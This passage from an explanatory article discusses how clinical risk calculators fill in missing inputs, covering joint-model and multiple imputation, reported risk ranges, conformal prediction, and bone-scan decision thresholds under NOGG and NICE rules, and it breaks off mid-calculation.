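If the variance of age is 100 and the covariance is 40, dividing the covariance by the variance gives 0.4, and the 55-year-old's expected pressure is 126 + 0.4 × 10 = 130. With two variables, this is the same as regression imputation. With more variables, the division becomes a matrix calculation that the program sets up for each patient, depending on which values are present.

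To fill in missing values, a calculator with eight inputs needs to store only 44 numbers (eight averages, eight variances and 28 covariances), whereas pattern submodels would need 256 formulas.

A joint model can also use facts that aren't inputs to the calculator. Nijman, Hoogland and colleagues call these auxiliary variables in *Real-time imputation of missing predictor values in clinical practice* (2020). For example, developers often leave LDL cholesterol out of a formula that already contains total cholesterol, because the two are so closely related that LDL adds little. For the same reason, a known LDL value is very useful for filling in a missing total cholesterol value.

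Yes-or-no inputs don't follow a bell curve, so a joint model may fill in a smoking status of 0.4. The risk formula accepts this value, but putting an average into a curved formula tends to underestimate the risk.

### Drawing several values

Multiple imputation avoids that problem by drawing complete, realistic values. For the adopted patient, a program might make 20 draws, about six "yes" and 14 "no". It computes a risk for each draw and averages the results, which gives close to 11.4%. Real patients are usually missing numbers as well as yes-or-no answers, and the same procedure works for both.

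Multiple imputation is hard to use for a new patient because standard software packages fill the gaps in a dataset but don't usually produce an imputation model that a clinic could apply to someone new. *Imputation and Missing Indicators for handling missing data in the development* (Sisk, Sperrin and colleagues, 2022) describes a workaround in which the program adds the new patient to the original development data and reruns the whole imputation. This takes time and computing power, and the clinic needs access to the records of everyone in the dataset.

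A joint model can avoid this problem because the program can draw values from the stored distribution instead of using only its average. Nijman and colleagues included this option in their code but filled in a single value in their tests because it was faster, gave the same answer each time, and let the clinician see the number the program had used. They acknowledge that multiple imputation would be better in principle for nonlinear formulas.

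| Method | What goes in the blank | What the program needs at the point of use |
|---|---|---|
| Assume absent or normal | "No", or a normal value | Nothing |
| Overall mean | The same average for everyone | One number per input |
| Group mean | The average for people of the same age, sex or ethnicity | A table or formula per input, and the patient's group |
| Regression imputation | A prediction from the known inputs | An equation per input, with fallbacks if several are missing |
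| Joint model | The expected value given everything known | Averages, variances and covariances of all variables |
| Multiple imputation | Several plausible values in turn | The development data, or a stored distribution to draw from |

### Preparing a calculator for missing inputs

The best way to handle missing values while developing a calculator depends on whether the finished calculator will also have to fill them in. Sisk and colleagues studied this with simulated datasets. Each had 10,000 patients, two related inputs and a disease that affected 10% of the patients. One input was missing for 10% to 75% of patients. The researchers varied the reasons for the gaps and the strength of the inputs' effects, which gave 864 settings, and generated 200 datasets for each. They fitted a logistic formula to half of each dataset and tested it on the other half.

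In the simulation, the usual practice of including the outcome in multiple imputation worked best if every future patient would have complete inputs. If the calculator would have to fill in values for future patients, leaving the outcome out during development as well worked better. The resulting weights were biased as estimates of each input's effect, but the predictions were better calibrated, probably because the weights suited the kind of filled-in values the calculator would receive in the clinic.

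Regression imputation performed badly whenever its equation included the outcome. The equation would fill in a higher cholesterol value for a patient who later had a heart attack, and the formula would then exaggerate the effect of cholesterol. Multiple imputation has less of this problem because its draws include random variation.

When the outcome was left out of the imputation, regression imputation did about as well as multiple imputation. In the family history example, by contrast, plugging in an average gave a much lower risk than averaging over the possibilities. The formula in that example came from patients with known family histories, whereas Sisk and colleagues fitted theirs to data that already contained filled-in values, so its weights could partly compensate for the curve. A simple method therefore does less harm when a developer plans for gaps from the start than when someone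 adds it to a finished calculator.

The researchers also tried adding a missing-value indicator, the constant that PREVENT uses for its optional inputs. This improved predictions slightly when the chance of a value being missing depended on the value itself or on the outcome. But it made predictions worse when missingness had depended on the outcome during development and every patient had complete inputs when the model was used.

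The simulation had only two inputs, and only one of them was ever missing. The reasons for missing data also stayed the same between development and use, but in practice they often change.

### Tests on real patients

Nijman and colleagues tested mean imputation and joint models on the records of 12,616 patients referred to a hospital in Utrecht for cardiovascular evaluation. They first filled in the existing gaps to get a complete dataset, which they treated as the truth. Then, for each patient, they fitted a calculator with eight inputs to all the other patients, deleted some of that patient's inputs, filled them back in, and compared the resulting weighted sum with the one from the complete data. The table gives the mean squared difference, so lower is better.

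| Deleted inputs | Mean imputation | Joint model | Joint model with auxiliary variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systolic pressure, smoking | 0.070 | 0.069 | 0.065 |
| Total and HDL cholesterol, blood pressure drugs, smoking, diabetes | 0.130 | 0.126 | 0.101 |
| Age, sex | 0.744 | 0.637 | 0.452 |

The joint model was always better than filling in the average, but without auxiliary variables the improvement was very small unless age and sex were missing. The researchers attribute this to weak correlations among the inputs other than age and sex.

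With five missing inputs, the mean squared difference of 0.130 corresponds to a typical error of 0.36 in the weighted sum, which multiplies or divides the patient's estimated rate of events by about 1.4. Someone with a true risk of 10% would typically get an estimate of around 7% or 14%. With auxiliary variables the factor is still almost 1.4, so even the best method in this test left large errors.

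Auxiliary variables may also help less in practice. The five deleted inputs included total and HDL cholesterol, but LDL remained available to help fill them in. Laboratories usually report all three from the same blood sample, so a patient who lacks one will often lack the others.

Averages and covariances from another group of patients made the results much worse. When Nijman and colleagues took them from a second Utrecht cohort of 3,880 patients, the error with five missing inputs rose from 0.130 to 0.193 for mean imputation and from 0.101 to 0.159 for the joint model with auxiliary variables. The cohorts differed a lot. In the original, 28% of patients smoked and 66% took blood pressure drugs, compared with 9% and 18% in the second, so averages from the second cohort would make the original patients look healthier than they were. Adding data from 1,500 local patients removed part of the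 added error. A clinic that installs a calculator with built-in averages should therefore check them against its own patients.

In their other study, Nijman and colleagues looked at the filled-in values instead of the resulting risks. Joint models and separate regression equations both came closer to the true values than averages did. They were most useful when several inputs were missing, and the improvement was not always substantial when only one was.

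*Population median imputation was noninferior to complex approaches for imputing missing values* (Berkelmans, Read and colleagues, 2022) found even less difference between simple and complex methods. The study used records of 419,533 Swedish patients with diabetes and checked the results on 226,953 Scottish ones. It compared five methods: filling in the median, predicting the missing value from the known ones, two kinds of pattern submodels, and a simple formula built from published effects of the known risk factors. All five had a C-index of about 0.82 in Sweden and 0.74 in Scotland. Their results differed only when the researchers deleted patients' ages.

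### Good averages and bad individual estimates

The results from Sweden and Scotland support using simple averages to rank a population, but they provide much less evidence about individual patients. Age dominates cardiovascular risk. In the Utrecht data, a formula with only age and sex had a C-index of 0.679, and one with all eight inputs had 0.705. The other six inputs added only 0.026, so even filling them in perfectly could improve the ranking only slightly over ignoring them.

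Calibration can also look good while individual estimates are wrong, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Two 55-year-olds without a reading might have true pressures of 110 and 150. In the invented calculator, their risks are 7.2% and 12.5%, with an average of 9.9%. Filling in 130 gives both 9.5%, which is close to that average. But the second person isn't offered a statin, even though their true risk is above the 10% threshold.

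The same thing happens with QRISK-type formulas. Pate and colleagues found that changing how they built the formula substantially shifted many patients' predicted risks but barely changed the C-index. They call the uncertainty from mean imputation "avoidable". *Comparing imputation approaches to handle systematically missing inputs in risk calculators* gives the extreme case for SCORE2, in which a program could ignore all of a patient's data and report the dataset's average risk, 2.1%.

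Filling in an average does the most harm to people whose true values are very abnormal. In the invented calculator, a 55-year-old with an unmeasured systolic pressure of 190 has a risk of 20.6%, but mean imputation gives 9.5%. Regression and joint models can do better only if something else in the record suggests that the pressure is high. Otherwise, the estimate gives the doctor no reason to suspect high pressure, and someone has to measure it.

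## Reporting the range of possible risks

Multiple imputation produces a separate risk for each value it draws. A calculator can average those risks into one figure, and it can also show how far apart they are. The spread is useful because a single figure looks the same whether its inputs were measured or guessed.

### From drawn values to a range

To produce a range, a program follows four steps:

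1. Find which values of the missing inputs are plausible for this patient, given the known inputs.
2. Draw one value at random for each missing input.
3. Compute the risk with those values.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several hundred times and sort the results.

The program can then report the average risk and the limits that contain the middle 95% of the results.

The 55-year-old in the invented calculator example has no blood pressure reading, but plausible values centre on 130 mmHg with a standard deviation of about 19. Five draws might be 104, 121, 128, 141 and 158, which give risks of 6.7%, 8.4%, 9.3%, 11.1% and 13.8%. Over thousands of draws, the risk averages 9.8%, and the middle 95% of results run from 5.7% to 15.5%. The average is the best single estimate of this patient's risk given what the clinic knows. The range describes what the calculator might report once someone measures the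 patient's blood pressure.

If several inputs are missing, the program has to draw their values jointly, because the inputs may be related. For example, people with high blood pressure also tend to have worse cholesterol. Drawing the two separately would pair a high value of one with a low value of the other too often, making the range of risks too narrow.

A range can mislead when the missing input is a yes-or-no fact. The adopted patient from the previous section has a risk of 4.7% without a family history and 26.9% with one. "Between 4.7% and 26.9%" suggests that the risk could be 15%, but it would not be 15% with or without a family history. Reporting both risks and the chance of each (70% for 4.7% and 30% for 26.9%) is clearer.

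Drawing hundreds of values takes computing time, but a formula can give nearly the same range. In a logistic calculator, uncertainty about a missing input adds the following amount to the variance of the weighted sum:

(weight of the input)² × (variance of its plausible values)

If several inputs are missing and their errors are independent, their contributions to the variance of the sum add up. For the 55-year-old, the standard deviation of the sum is 0.015 × 19 = 0.285. About 90% of a bell curve lies within 1.645 standard deviations of its centre, so the sum runs from −2.72 to −1.78, which gives a 90% range for the risk of 6.2% to 14.4%.

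*Causally Constrained and Uncertainty-Aware Cardiopulmonary Risk Prediction* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a more elaborate version of this formula in a research model that predicts cardiovascular death and lung cancer. With up to 60% of the inputs missing, the model's ranges differed in width from simulated ones by at most 2.3% on average. The calculation took 1 to 3 milliseconds per patient, so speed is no longer a good reason to fill in a single value for a missing input.

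The width of a range in percentage points depends on the patient's risk as well as on how much information is missing. For example, a missing blood pressure gives a 95% range of about 1.2% to 3.4% for someone whose risk is around 2%, and 20% to 43% for someone whose risk is around 30%. Lai and colleagues therefore ranked records by the uncertainty in the weighted sum. When they set aside the 30% of records with the most uncertainty from missing data, the model ranked the remaining patients better. Its AUC, a measure similar to the C-index, rose by 0.013 in one dataset and 0.061 in another. This is some evidence that the model predicts patients' outcomes less reliably when this uncertainty is high.

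### SCORE2 without blood pressure or cholesterol

Mühlemann, Stange and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing imputation approaches to handle systematically missing inputs in risk calculators*, tested ranges on SCORE2, the European cardiovascular calculator. They used the records of 359 women aged 40 to 69 from the gynecology department of a hospital in Bern. The records contained every SCORE2 input, so the researchers could hide some and test how well each method worked without them. They hid total cholesterol, HDL cholesterol and systolic blood pressure, the inputs that require a measurement.

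They compared five methods, three of which give a single figure:

- **Plain averages:** fill in the average values of the other women.
- **Expected values:** fill in the values that a joint model predicts from the woman's age and BMI.
- **Averaged draws:** draw values with chained equations, a form of multiple imputation that predicts each missing input from the others in turn, and average the resulting risks.
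- **Joint distribution:** draw values from the joint model and keep all the resulting risks.
- **Chained distribution:** draw values with chained equations and keep all the resulting risks.

One of their examples is an invented 60-year-old woman who smokes, has no diabetes and has a BMI of 23. Her blood pressure is 150, her total cholesterol 5.1 and her HDL cholesterol 1.6, which gives a SCORE2 risk of 11.2%. Without those three measurements, plain averages give 8.2%, expected values 8.5% and averaged draws 7.7%. These estimates are low mainly because nothing in her age or BMI suggests a blood pressure of 150. The dataset average was 124, and the joint model predicted 126.

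The two distributions don't identify the right figure either, but both include 11.2% among their more extreme draws. About 95% of the drawn risks are above 5%, the researchers' cut-off for high risk. A doctor could therefore be fairly confident that the patient is at high risk without knowing how high the risk is.

Using more of the patient's data doesn't always improve the estimate. Another invented patient, a 65-year-old non-smoker with a BMI of 37, has a full-information risk of 4.3%. Filling in plain averages gives 4.0%. The joint model fills in a blood pressure of 138 because of her high BMI, but her actual pressure is 110. Its estimate of 5.3% is further from the full-information risk and on the wrong side of the 5% cut-off.

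### Measuring the error of a range

The main test was leave-one-out. The researchers treated each of the 359 women in turn as a new patient, built the imputation from the other 358, and compared the result with her actual SCORE2 risk.

It isn't enough to check whether a range contains the right answer, because a range of 0% to 100% always does. Mühlemann and colleagues used the continuous ranked probability score, which penalises a forecast both for being far from the truth and for being wider than necessary. For a single figure, the score is its distance from the true value. For a set of draws, it is

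(average distance from a draw to the true value) − ½ × (average distance between two draws)

Lower scores are better. Suppose a woman's true risk is 3%. A single estimate of 2% scores 1, while draws of 1%, 2% and 3% score 0.56. If her true risk is 2%, the single estimate scores a perfect 0 and the draws score 0.22. Reporting a distribution therefore improves the score when the single estimate is wrong by more than it worsens the score when the estimate is right.

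The table gives the average scores, which are in percentage points of risk.

| Method | Total cholesterol missing | Both cholesterol values missing | Cholesterol and blood pressure missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averages | 0.145 | 0.395 | 0.547 |
| Averaged draws | 0.153 | 0.383 | 0.526 |
| Expected values | 0.142 | 0.355 | 0.483 |
| Joint distribution | 0.100 | 0.256 | 0.352 |
| Chained distribution | 0.101 | 0.257 | 0.346 |

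With all three measurements missing, the score falls by 37% between plain averages and the chained distribution, from 0.547 to 0.346. Most of that improvement comes from reporting the uncertainty rather than from better guesses about the women. The joint model's expected values, which are its best single guesses, lower the score only to 0.483. Keeping the joint model's whole distribution lowers its score by a further 27%, close to the 29% drop expected from reporting any correctly calibrated bell curve instead of just its centre. So the distributions represent the calculator's uncertainty more accurately, but they contain little more information about each woman than the single figures do.

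Better guesses require more information. When the researchers left BMI out of the imputation, the chained distribution's score rose from 0.346 to 0.385.

The Brier score measures forecasts about a yes-or-no question, such as whether a woman's SCORE2 risk is above 5%. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the answer, with "yes" counted as 1 and "no" as 0. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the answer is yes and 0.64 if it is no. A single risk figure counts as a forecast of either 0% or 100%, so its average Brier score is the share of women it puts on the wrong side of the cut-off. With all three measurements missing, plain averages scored 0.045, the joint distribution 0.033 and the chained distribution 0.031.

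A distribution also lets a clinic choose how cautious to be. Of the 359 women, 26 had a SCORE2 risk above 5%. The table shows how many of those 26 each rule missed, and how many of the other 333 women it flagged by mistake.

| Rule for flagging a woman as high risk | High-risk women missed | Other women flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averages give more than 5% | 16 | 0 |
| Expected values give more than 5% | 13 | 4 |
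| Averaged draws give more than 5% | 12 | 2 |
| Chained distribution: at least a 30% chance of being above 5% | 10 | 9 |
| Chained distribution: at least a 10% chance | 4 | 15 |
| Chained distribution: at least a 5% chance | 1 | 25 |
| Chained distribution: at least a 1% chance | 0 | 56 |

A false alarm leads to little more than a blood test, so the researchers favour a low cut-off. The comparison is somewhat unfair, though, because a clinic that used plain averages could also catch more high-risk women by flagging everyone with an estimate above, say, 3%. The study doesn't report how well that would work.

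A more important limit is that the researchers scored every method on how closely it reproduced the figure SCORE2 would have given with complete inputs, not on how well it predicted later heart attacks and strokes. If SCORE2 overestimates risk in Swiss women, a method with a perfect score would overestimate it too. The imputation also drew on other patients of the same clinic. Averages and correlations from another population increased the errors in the Utrecht tests, and they would also put a range in the wrong place.

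Statisticians disagree about whether calculators should use multiple imputation for new patients. Nijman and colleagues recommend it for real-time use, while *Combining Missing Data Imputation and Internal Validation in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* argues that a single predicted value suits risk prediction better. A single value may be enough for a clinic that wants only one risk estimate, but it can't show how much that estimate depends on the missing input.

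### Uncertainty that the range leaves out

A range from drawn values reflects uncertainty about the missing inputs but not about the calculator's formula, whose weights the developers estimated from a limited number of patients. In *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) built two versions of a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack, one from 40,830 patients and one from 500. In the 500-patient version, one patient's estimated risk was 24%, with a 95% interval of about 8% to 58%, even though no input was missing.

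QRISK's developers had millions of records, so this kind of uncertainty is small. Pate and colleagues built a version with QRISK2's inputs from English general-practice records. For women with a predicted risk of 9% to 10%, the average confidence interval was only 9.1% to 9.9%. They then changed the model one step at a time and recalculated the same people's risks. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it, and each range contains the recalculated risks of 95% of the people who started at 9% to 10%.

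| Change to the model | New risks, women | New risks, men |
|---|---|---|
| Use QRISK3's inputs | 8.0–13.5% | 8.4–11.8% |
| Add inputs such as anxiety, alcohol abuse and number of prescriptions | 7.7–16.1% | 8.3–13.8% |
| Add a time trend | 4.9–15.0% | 5.5–13.2% |
| Add region | 4.6–15.5% | 5.1–13.7% |
| Draw missing measurements instead of using averages | 4.4–16.3% | 4.6–15.8% |

Women who had all received nearly the same score therefore had risks from 4.4% to 16.3% under the fullest alternative. Little of that spread came from how missing inputs were filled. The last two rows use the same formula and differ only in the method of filling gaps, and switching to drawn values widened the women's range by only one percentage point. The men's range widened by 2.6 points, possibly because their records had more gaps. These figures understate the effect on a patient with missing measurements,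 because the groups also include people with complete records, whose risks didn't change at this step.

Pate and colleagues identify the time trend as the largest source of variation. Among people with the same inputs, the rate of cardiovascular events fell by about 4% a year in records from 1998 to 2015. At that pace the rate halves in 17 years, so a formula that ignores the date overestimates the risk of recent patients. When the researchers applied the fullest model to people eligible for an assessment in 2016, 57% of those above the 10% statin threshold dropped below it, equivalent to about 3.8 million people in England.

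Risk also varies between general practices for reasons that QRISK3's inputs don't capture. In records from 3.6 million patients at 392 practices, the rate of cardiovascular events ranged from 0.4 to 1.3 per 100 patients a year. Adjusting the model for each practice gives people with a QRISK3 score of 10% new risks mostly between 7.2% and 13.7%. Chance differences between practices explain only a small part of this spread. Like the other changes, the adjustment barely affects the C-index, which rises from 0.850 to 0.852. Some of the variation may come from record-keeping. The share of patients with no recorded BMI was 19% at some practices and 60% at others.

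Other risk factors, such as diet and exercise, were not in the database, and Pate and colleagues expect the true uncertainty to be far larger than they could measure. A range that reflects only a missing blood pressure therefore understates the uncertainty about a patient's risk. A calculator that shows such a range should label it as the effect of the missing reading, because readers may otherwise mistake it for the total uncertainty.

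### Ranges that are right only on average

Conformal prediction builds ranges without a model of how the inputs vary. Developers set aside data from past patients whose outcomes they know and record how far the model's predictions were from those outcomes. If 90% of the errors were smaller than some amount, the program extends the range by that amount above and below each new prediction. The range contains the true outcome at least 90% of the time, as long as new patients resemble those in the set-aside data.

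*Conformal Prediction with Missing Values* (Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues, 2023) proved that this guarantee still holds if the program fills in missing inputs first, for almost any imputation method and any reason the inputs are missing. But the 90% is an average over all patients, and the rate can be lower for patients who lack a particular input.

For example, suppose a model predicts a laboratory value, and its errors have a standard deviation of 10 units when every input is known. A tenth of patients are missing one important input, which adds variation with a standard deviation of 20 units. The model's errors for these patients then have a standard deviation of √(10² + 20²), or about 22 units. If the program reports a range of the same width for everyone, the range must extend about 18.4 units on either side of the prediction to contain the true value for 90% of all patients. That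 range contains the true value for 93% of patients with complete data but only 59% of those missing the input.

Zaffran and colleagues consider it unfair for a patient to get a less reliable range because a reading is missing through bad luck, such as a device failing or someone forgetting to fill in a form. An input can also be missing for everyone at a particular hospital, so the people with unreliable ranges may share a neighbourhood or income level.

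One remedy is to calculate the errors separately for each combination of missing inputs. *Fair Conformal Prediction for Incomplete Covariate Data* (2025) points out that very few past patients may share a given combination, which is also a problem for pattern submodels.

Zaffran and colleagues instead hide data from the patients they set aside. If the new patient has no blood pressure reading, the program deletes blood pressure from those patients' records too, fills in estimates and measures the model's errors. The range then reflects how well the model predicts without that input. Their proof that this works for every combination of missing inputs assumes that values are missing completely at random.

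They tested the method on 28,855 severely injured patients, using a model that predicted each patient's level of platelets (blood cells that help clotting) on arrival at the hospital. The standard ranges contained the true level more than 90% of the time overall but less often than that for patients with complete data, which shows that patients with missing data aren't always the ones who get less reliable ranges. The new method raised the rate for patients with complete data above 90%, and its ranges were narrower on average.

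Later work relaxes the assumption about why values are missing. In *Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction*, Fan, Park and colleagues (2025) combine multiple imputation with reweighting of past patients. They prove that their ranges are valid for each combination of missing inputs, regardless of why values are missing. The ranges are also narrower than those of earlier methods with that property. However, *Beyond Imputation* (2026) notes that guaranteeing coverage for every combination can still make the ranges too wide to be informative.

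These methods produce a range for the outcome, not the risk, so they don't directly solve the problem for a risk calculator. A range makes sense for platelet levels, which vary continuously, but a heart attack either happens or doesn't, so the only possible answers are "yes", "no" and "either". For a patient with a 15% risk, a 90% guarantee generally requires "either", which doesn't help with deciding on a statin. The lesson about averages still applies to ranges from drawn values, so a developer who finds that 95% of them contain the full-information risk should check that figure separately for patients missing a blood pressure reading and patients missing a cholesterol reading.

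### Guidance and current practice

Riley and colleagues recommend that clinical prediction models indicate how uncertain their estimates are. They don't recommend showing this to every patient by default, since some may find it confusing or worrying. Their main concern is uncertainty from the data used to build the model, but much of their argument also applies to missing inputs. A doctor can only discuss how uncertain an estimate is if the calculator reports it. How narrow the range needs to be depends on the decision. *A decomposition of Fisher’s information to inform sample size* points out that an interval of 30% to 95% may be acceptable if every risk in it counts as high.

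Most calculators still report a single figure. Among tools for traumatic brain injury, CRASH displays an interval but IMPACT doesn't. For a hypothetical 54-year-old, CRASH gives a 59% risk of death or severe disability within six months, with an interval of 47.7% to 69.3%. That interval comes from uncertainty in the model's weights, not from missing inputs.

No calculator in routine use appears to show such a range, and Mühlemann and colleagues also observe that medical risk calculators don't yet use this approach widely. The closest example is a proposal for a calculator that estimates the survival of hospitalized COVID-19 patients. In *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, Levy, Coppa and colleagues (2022) built its models from the records of a New York hospital system. All three initial models used the patient's blood lactate level,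 which was missing for 44% of patients. Levy and colleagues suggest that a real-time version could give clinicians the average risk and the range from multiple imputation, so they can see how much the missing values matter.

Their own imputation used five draws per missing value, which is too few to show the range of possible risks. Even with a perfect imputation model, the patient's full-information risk would fall below the lowest or above the highest of the five resulting risks a third of the time.

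## Deciding whether the missing input matters

A missing input matters when some plausible value of it would change what the doctor should do. The invented calculator gives the 55-year-old without a blood pressure reading a 95% range for risk of 5.7% to 15.5%. If the treatment threshold is 10%, the reading could change the decision. If the threshold is 20%, it almost certainly couldn't, and the doctor can decide without it. British fracture guidelines have used this idea for years to decide who needs a bone scan.

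### Fracture risk without a bone scan

FRAX estimates the ten-year risk of a major osteoporotic fracture (a break of the hip, spine, forearm or upper arm caused by weak bones). Patients can report most of its inputs, such as age, smoking, previous fractures and steroid use. Bone density is optional because it requires a DXA scan (a low-dose X-ray).

English clinics most often decide who needs that scan with rules from the National Osteoporosis Guideline Group (NOGG). NOGG's *Intervention thresholds and strategy* compares a patient's FRAX risk without bone density with three thresholds, which rise with age until 70:

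| Age | Lower assessment threshold | Intervention threshold | Upper assessment threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.4% | 7.3% | 8.8% |
| 60 | 6.0% | 12.2% | 14.6% |
| 70 | 11.1% | 20.3% | 24.4% |

A 60-year-old woman with a risk below 6.0% gets lifestyle advice and no scan. If her risk is between 6.0% and 14.6%, she has a scan, and her doctor recalculates FRAX with the result. She then qualifies for treatment if the new figure is above 12.2%, or if her risk of a hip fracture is above a separate threshold. If her first estimate is above 14.6%, she qualifies for treatment without waiting for a scan. She may still have one, but only to guide the choice of drug and to provide a baseline for later measurements.

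Some people in the middle group can't have a scan, perhaps because they are too frail to lie flat. NOGG recommends treating them if their first estimate is above the intervention threshold or if they have already had a fragility fracture (a break from a minor fall or less).

Up to age 70, the intervention threshold is the risk of a woman of the same age who has already had a fracture. The upper assessment threshold is 1.2 times as high. According to *Osteoporosis treatment in Austria*, which applies the British method to another country, NOGG sets it there to minimise the chance that a scan would move someone from high risk to low risk or the reverse. The lower assessment threshold is the risk of a woman of the same age with no clinical risk factors, because existing guidelines didn't call for scans in such women.

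The thresholds are lopsided as a result. At age 60, a woman just above the lower threshold would qualify for treatment only if a scan doubled her estimated risk. A woman just above the upper threshold would fall below the intervention threshold if a scan cut her estimated risk by 17%. Some people who start treatment without waiting for a scan would therefore not have qualified if they had been scanned first. This is less common because FRAX already picks out people with low bone density. Among women aged 70 or over, those FRAX classes as high risk without a scan have a bone density about one standard deviation below that of the low-risk group.

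How often a bone density scan changes a patient's category depends heavily on how many patients are near the threshold. In *Community-based evaluation of Saudi FRAX with and without BMD*, adding bone density moved only one participant into the high-risk category for major fractures and 17 (1.2%) for hip fractures. In a Danish cohort of 1,960 patients, adding it to a different formula moved 27% across an 8.5% threshold.

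A scan can change a patient's risk category without making it more accurate. The Danish study, *Does bone mineral density improve the predictive accuracy of fracture risk assessment?*, also counted who went on to have a fracture: 4.0% of the 227 patients whom the scan moved above the threshold, and 3.3% of the 302 whom it moved below. These rates are almost the same, so the scans would have changed many treatments without targeting them much better. However, the comparison rests on only 19 fractures.

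### NICE's new rule

In 2012, NICE told doctors to consider a scan for people whose risk was close to an intervention threshold, because the result might reclassify them. It left the thresholds to other bodies. NICE's *Osteoporosis* (2026), published on 29 July, replaced that guideline. Doctors should now consider a scan for anyone whose ten-year risk is 10% or more, regardless of age. According to Guideline Central, which summarises medical guidelines, people aged 30 and over should be offered a scan even without a FRAX score if they have had a hip or spinal fragility fracture, two or more fragility fractures of any kind, or a major fragility fracture in the last two years.

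The new rule has no upper threshold above which treatment starts without a scan, which may be partly because the scan has a different role. In the NICE draft of January 2026, treatment depended mainly on fracture history and on the T-score, the number of standard deviations by which a person's bone density differs from that of a healthy young adult. A T-score of −2.5 or less was enough on its own to justify treatment for anyone who met the criteria for a scan. Under such criteria, a scan could change the decision for almost anyone who hasn't broken a hip or vertebra. Scanning only people whose treatment could change would therefore exclude very few, and the committee had to consider how often a scan would change treatment and at what cost.

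NICE's *Effectiveness of fragility fracture risk prediction tools* (2026), the draft evidence review behind the guideline, compared several rules on a simulated population of women over 50 with a previous fracture or another risk factor. Under the two fixed thresholds in the table, everyone with a previous hip or spinal fracture also gets a scan.

| Rule | Women eligible for a scan | Women eligible for treatment |
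|---|---|---|
| NOGG | 89% | 44% |
| Scan from a risk of 5% | 95% | 47% |
| Scan from a risk of 10% | 68% | 41% |

A scan costs £84 and the appointment to discuss it costs £59. Lowering the threshold from 10% to 5% would cost £581 for each additional person who qualified for treatment. The missing scan matters for those people because it would make them eligible. The committee still judged that a 5% threshold would lead to too many scans, partly because treatment trials rarely included people with risks below 10%, so the benefit of treating them is uncertain. It thought a 20% threshold would miss too many people who could benefit from early treatment.

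NICE acknowledges that the simulation can't show whether treating fewer people is better or worse. The change is largest for younger women. Among those aged 50 to 54 with a risk factor, more than 90% qualify for a scan under NOGG's rule and fewer than 20% under the 10% rule. The Royal Osteoporosis Society's *NICE updates osteoporosis guidelines* (2026) tells patients that some may not need a scan if it is unlikely to change their care.

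A scan can also affect which drug a patient gets. Bone-forming drugs require a bone density measurement first, and the committee advised against starting a drug that slows bone loss and then switching to a bone-forming one. If the wait for scans is long, doctors can therefore fast-track the patients who are likely to need a bone-forming drug and start treating the others straight away. The others still need a scan as a baseline, but the missing result doesn't affect the immediate decision.

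### Testing thresholds

The doctors Pauker and Kassirer worked out when a test is worth doing in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). They compared three options: withhold treatment, treat without testing, or test and treat only if the result is positive. The best option depends on the probability of disease and on five quantities:

- N, the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease
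- H, the harm of treating someone who doesn't
- T, the harm or cost of the test, in the same units
- s, the share of people with the disease who test positive
- f, the share of people without the disease who test positive

If no test is available, treatment is worthwhile from a probability of H / (H + N). A treatment threshold of 10% therefore implies that N is nine times H. With a test, there are two thresholds:

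testing threshold = (fH + T) / (fH + sN)

test-treatment threshold = ((1 − f)H − T) / ((1 − f)H + (1 − s)N)

Testing makes sense only when the probability lies between the testing threshold and the test-treatment threshold. Below that range, the doctor neither tests nor treats, because even a positive result would leave the probability too low to justify both the test and the treatment. Above it, the doctor treats without testing, since a negative result would not lower the probability enough to make testing worthwhile. NOGG's two assessment thresholds divide patients in the same way, although NOGG didn't derive them from these formulas.

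A question about a risk factor can also serve as a test. The adopted patient from the section on filling in missing values doesn't know their family history. Among 1,000 similar patients, 114 have the disease, and 81 of those have a family history, so s is 0.71. Of the 886 without the disease, 219 have a family history, so f is 0.25. If finding out has no downside, the thresholds are about 4% and 22%. The adopted patient's risk of 11.4% is between them, so the doctor should try to find out the family history before treating.

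The gap between the thresholds narrows as the burden of finding out increases. If that burden is 0.3 times the harm of an unnecessary treatment, the thresholds are about 8% and 13%. Above about 0.41 times that harm, the gap disappears, and finding out isn't worthwhile at any level of risk.

### Same-decision probability

The simplest way to check whether a missing input matters is to calculate the risk at its lowest and highest plausible values. If both results are on the same side of the threshold, the input can't change the decision, provided the risk only rises or only falls as the input increases. This check doesn't require knowing how likely each value is. If the results are on different sides, the next step is to estimate how likely the input is to change the decision.

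The same-decision probability, which the computer scientists Choi, Xue and Darwiche proposed, is the probability that today's decision would stand once the missing input was known:

same-decision probability = sum over all values x of P(x) × [1 if x gives the same decision, otherwise 0]

P(x) is the probability of each value of the missing input, given what the doctor already knows. *A Taxonomy of Explainable Bayesian Networks* (2021) presents the same-decision probability as a measure of confidence in a decision. In its example, a program uses other facts about a patient to decide whether they smoke, with a threshold of 55%. One of the program's decisions has a same-decision probability of 84%.

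The adopted patient's average risk of 11.4% is above a 10% threshold, so the doctor treats the patient. There is a 70% chance that the patient has no family history, which would lower the risk to 4.7% and reverse the decision. There is a 30% chance that the patient has one, which would raise the risk to 26.9% and leave the decision unchanged, so the same-decision probability is 0.3.

Even with a value that low, treatment is the better choice if nobody can find out the family history, because the minority with a high risk gain more from it than the majority lose. But the decision could easily change, and it also depends on the 30% figure, since the average risk would fall below 10% if fewer than about 24% of similar patients had a family history.

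A calculator that already draws values for missing inputs can estimate the same-decision probability as the share of draws that lead to the same decision as the average risk. For the 55-year-old, the average risk is 9.8%, which is below the 10% threshold for offering a statin, so the decision is not to offer one. The risk reaches 10% at a blood pressure of 134 mmHg, and about 57% of plausible blood pressures are below that, so the same-decision probability is about 0.57.

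### Value of information

The same-decision probability counts every changed decision equally, whether the patient's risk ends up just over the threshold or far above it. The value of information also accounts for how much better the new decision would be. It is the expected outcome if the doctor learns the missing fact and then chooses, minus the expected outcome if they choose now.

Treating someone with a risk of p gains N with probability p and loses H with probability 1 − p. If B stands for N + H, and t for the threshold, this works out as

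expected gain from treatment = pN − (1 − p)H = (p − t) × B

If side effects are equally bad for everyone, B is the full benefit of treatment to someone with the disease, before subtracting the side effects. Leaving a patient untreated gains nothing, so the value of information is

B × [sum over all values x of P(x) × max(0, risk at x − t) − max(0, average risk − t)]

For the adopted patient:

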